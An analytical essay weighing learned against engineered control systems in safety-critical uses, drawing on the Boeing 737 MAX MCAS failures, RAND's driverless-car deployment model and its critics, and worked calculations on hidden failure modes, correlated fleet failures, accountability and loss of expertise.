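The Boeing 737 MAX was certified, but two crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Its flight control computer contained a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. According to a Senate Commerce Committee document, a short rule activated MCAS in manual flight, with the flaps retracted, when the measured angle passed a threshold that depended on speed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the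 Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that in both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The FAA (2020) listed seven problems to fix, three of which were decisions about what MCAS should do. MCAS relied on one sensor, it could act again five seconds after the pilot had corrected it, and each command moved the stabiliser on the tail by a fixed amount, whatever the stabiliser's position.

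A design review could have found all three. Aviation Week's *Boeing engineer raised MCAS concerns in 2015* reports that a Boeing engineer questioned the reliance on a single point of failure in December of that year. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel, found that the documents sent to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The safety assessments also were not kept up to date as the design changed.

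Reviewers would not have found every error by reading the design. Boeing assumed that pilots would immediately re-trim the aircraft to relieve heavy control forces, and the crews didn't respond as expected. Reviewers could read that assumption, but they needed trials with ordinary pilots and several simultaneous alarms to learn that it was wrong.

If a neural network had done the job of MCAS, reviewers could still have seen from its inputs that it used one sensor. But they would have had to test it with a stuck sensor to discover that it would keep pushing the nose down, because they could not have read this in its weights. The network would also have been harder to repair. Boeing gave MCAS a second sensor, limited it to one activation per event and capped how far it could move the stabiliser, and the FAA could check each change against the fault it addressed.

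So a readable design doesn't guarantee that anyone has understood it, but it makes errors easier to find and fix. The MAX is also an exception. The Joint Authorities Technical Review credits the FAA's certification process with a major role in keeping fatal airliner crashes to a worldwide average of one per 2.5 to 3 million flights.

### What delay costs

Suppose an engineered system fails once per million hours and a learned one appears to fail once per five million. A fleet that runs 10 million hours a year would have ten failures a year with the first and two with the second. If regulators wait five years for better evidence and the lower rate turns out to be real, the delay will have led to 40 additional failures.

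*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) makes this argument for driverless cars, using a model built at the research organisation RAND. It compares allowing the cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting saved no lives under any of the conditions tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

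RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and reach the same share in 30 years, but save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The cars are safer than people from the first day, and they improve faster when more of them are on the road. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that waiting could cost about the same number of lives as early release if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which they consider implausible. Kalra also thought that the best threshold probably lay somewhere between the two policies, because public anger over one crash could halt the industry. (RAND disclosed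 that Kalra's husband led a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that this had no influence on the work.)

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, reply that the model assumed everyone knew how safe the cars were at launch. In practice, developers have an estimate with wide error bars, largely because of rare events. Suppose there are 50 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring on average once per 100 million miles. A developer who records 100 million miles has a 37% chance of missing any particular kind, and so would miss about 18 of them. Together, those 18 occur about once every 5.5 million miles. If the car handled them so badly that one in 17 killed somebody, they alone would match the death rate of human drivers.

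Koopman and Wagner think safety can't be proven before release. They would instead accept a reasonable expectation of safety if the company followed good engineering practice, watched closely for near misses and fixed their causes before people died.

Other critics object to counting total deaths. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that US road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would call that acceptable. Waymo's record shows no such shift, so the example supports measuring who gets hurt more than it supports delay. A contributor to Issues in Science and Technology (2019) complains that promoters of driverless cars neglect other ways to prevent road deaths. That is a fair objection to blaming every death on delay, but the other measures would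 also take time, and a country can pursue them alongside driverless cars.

### A hidden failure mode

The case for caution starts from the same two systems. Suppose the learned one might have a hidden failure mode that would add 100 failures per million hours, and the chance that it does is q. Its expected failure rate per million hours is then

0.2 + 100q

This exceeds the engineered system's rate of 1 once q passes 0.8%. If nobody can intervene after release, even someone who is 99% sure that the mode doesn't exist should therefore prefer the engineered system.

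Testing would usually reveal a failure mode this frequent. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free hours would rule it out if the tests included its trigger, though that is too few hours to measure a rate of 0.2 per million. The danger is a trigger that the tests didn't include, such as the upgrade of another model that led ECMWF's learned system to forecast false rain.

Intervention changes the result greatly. The table assumes that the fleet runs 100 million hours over ten years, that the mode is active from the start, and that the engineered system would fail 100 times in that period.

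| Response to the hidden mode | Failures without the mode | Failures with it | Learned system is worse if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 10,020 | 0.8% |
| A backup catches 90% of the mode's failures | 20 | 1,020 | 8% |
| Operators return to the engineered system after 1 million hours (five weeks) | 20 | 199 | 45% |
| They return to it after 100,000 hours (four days) | 20 | 110 | 89% |

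Gradual deployment gives operators more time to react. The full fleet would have about 83 failures from the hidden mode in its first month. A pilot fleet running 10,000 hours a month would average one a month, with a 95% chance of at least one within three months. If near misses were ten times as common as failures, the operators would probably notice the problem before the first accident. But a pilot in summer can't reveal a fault that snow triggers, so operators have to repeat the precautions whenever the conditions or the software change.

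Advocates of deployment can also fairly reply that the engineered system may have a hidden mode too. If the chance of an equally bad one is r, the engineered system's expected rate is 1 + 100r, and the learned system is better as long as q is less than r plus 0.8 percentage points. After the 737 MAX, nobody can assume that r is zero. However, engineers can use a readable design and decades of service to argue that r is small, and they have much less basis for estimating q. They may disagree about whether q is 0.1% or 10%. If r is small and there is no way to intervene, the learned system is better at 0.1% and worse at 10%.

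### When every copy fails at once

The expected failure rate also doesn't show how failures cluster. Suppose each of 1,000 driverless taxis breaks down on one day in 1,000, for an average of one breakdown a day. If the breakdowns are independent, ten or more will happen on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If they all share one trigger, the average is the same, but all 1,000 taxis could stop together about once every three years. A city can tow one taxi a day, but 1,000 stopped taxis could block its ambulances. Koopman lists blocked intersections during a power cut among the hazards of driverless taxis.

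This weakens the case for monitoring, because the first failure may come only minutes before the rest. Operators can release updates to a few vehicles at a time, which helps if an update triggers the failures but not if a power cut does.

Copies of conventional software also share flaws, and every 737 MAX was built with the same flaw in MCAS. Separately written programs may share errors too. When Rønning and colleagues compared pairs of filters on the easy recordings, they found much less overconfidence than when they compared the filters with the reference positions. Errors shared by the filters could explain the difference, but so could errors in the reference positions. A conventional backup is therefore useful only if it can avoid the learned system's mistakes, and engineers have to check whether it can.

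The one advantage of identical copies is that a single repair fixes all of them. The FAA grounded the whole MAX fleet, and Boeing corrected MCAS with a software update. Nobody can retrain every human driver that way after an accident.

### Who answers for it, and who can repair it

After the MAX crashes, investigators could connect specific decisions to their consequences. They found the engineer's question about the single sensor, the assumption about pilots, and a decision to remove information about MCAS from the draft crew operating manual. If a network causes a crash, records may show who chose the training data and who approved the release, but no person chose the particular behaviour that killed someone. The best explanation victims' families ever get may be that the network had learned the wrong thing.

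The best reply is that a company can be responsible for releasing a dangerous product even if nobody can explain each of its outputs. Investigators can also disagree about who is to blame when the design is readable. AIN (2022) reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board disputed the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the crew had followed the procedure, and wanted the pilots' handling of trim and thrust named as a cause alongside MCAS. Koopman would rather ask whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash, whoever was at fault. Investigators can often answer that from recordings and simulations without understanding the network, though they may still not know how to prevent the next crash.

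Prevention depends on people who know the subject. The FAA's review of the MAX repairs took 22 months and more than 60,000 hours of work by engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff. If learned models replace engineered ones for a generation, fewer people will have a reason to learn the subject. This is mostly a prediction, but the MAX gives some idea of the danger. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the FAA office overseeing Boeing had limited experience with key technical aspects of the aircraft, and that the agency knew too little about MCAS to independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

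That shortage arose with conventional software, so keeping engineered algorithms doesn't by itself preserve expertise. Developers can also correct a learned model by adding examples and retraining it, which may take fewer specialists than redesigning an algorithm. But someone still has to recognise a wrong output and know what the right one would be.

Keeping the engineered system in regular use as a fallback would preserve some of that knowledge, but operators would have to maintain two systems. Without that work, the fallback may not perform as expected when they need it. In the hidden-mode example, suppose neglect raised the engineered system's failure rate from 1 to 10 per million hours. Operators who returned to it after four days would then have about 1,000 failures over the ten years instead of 110. The learned system would be a worse choice than a well-maintained engineered one if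 q were above 8%, instead of 89%.
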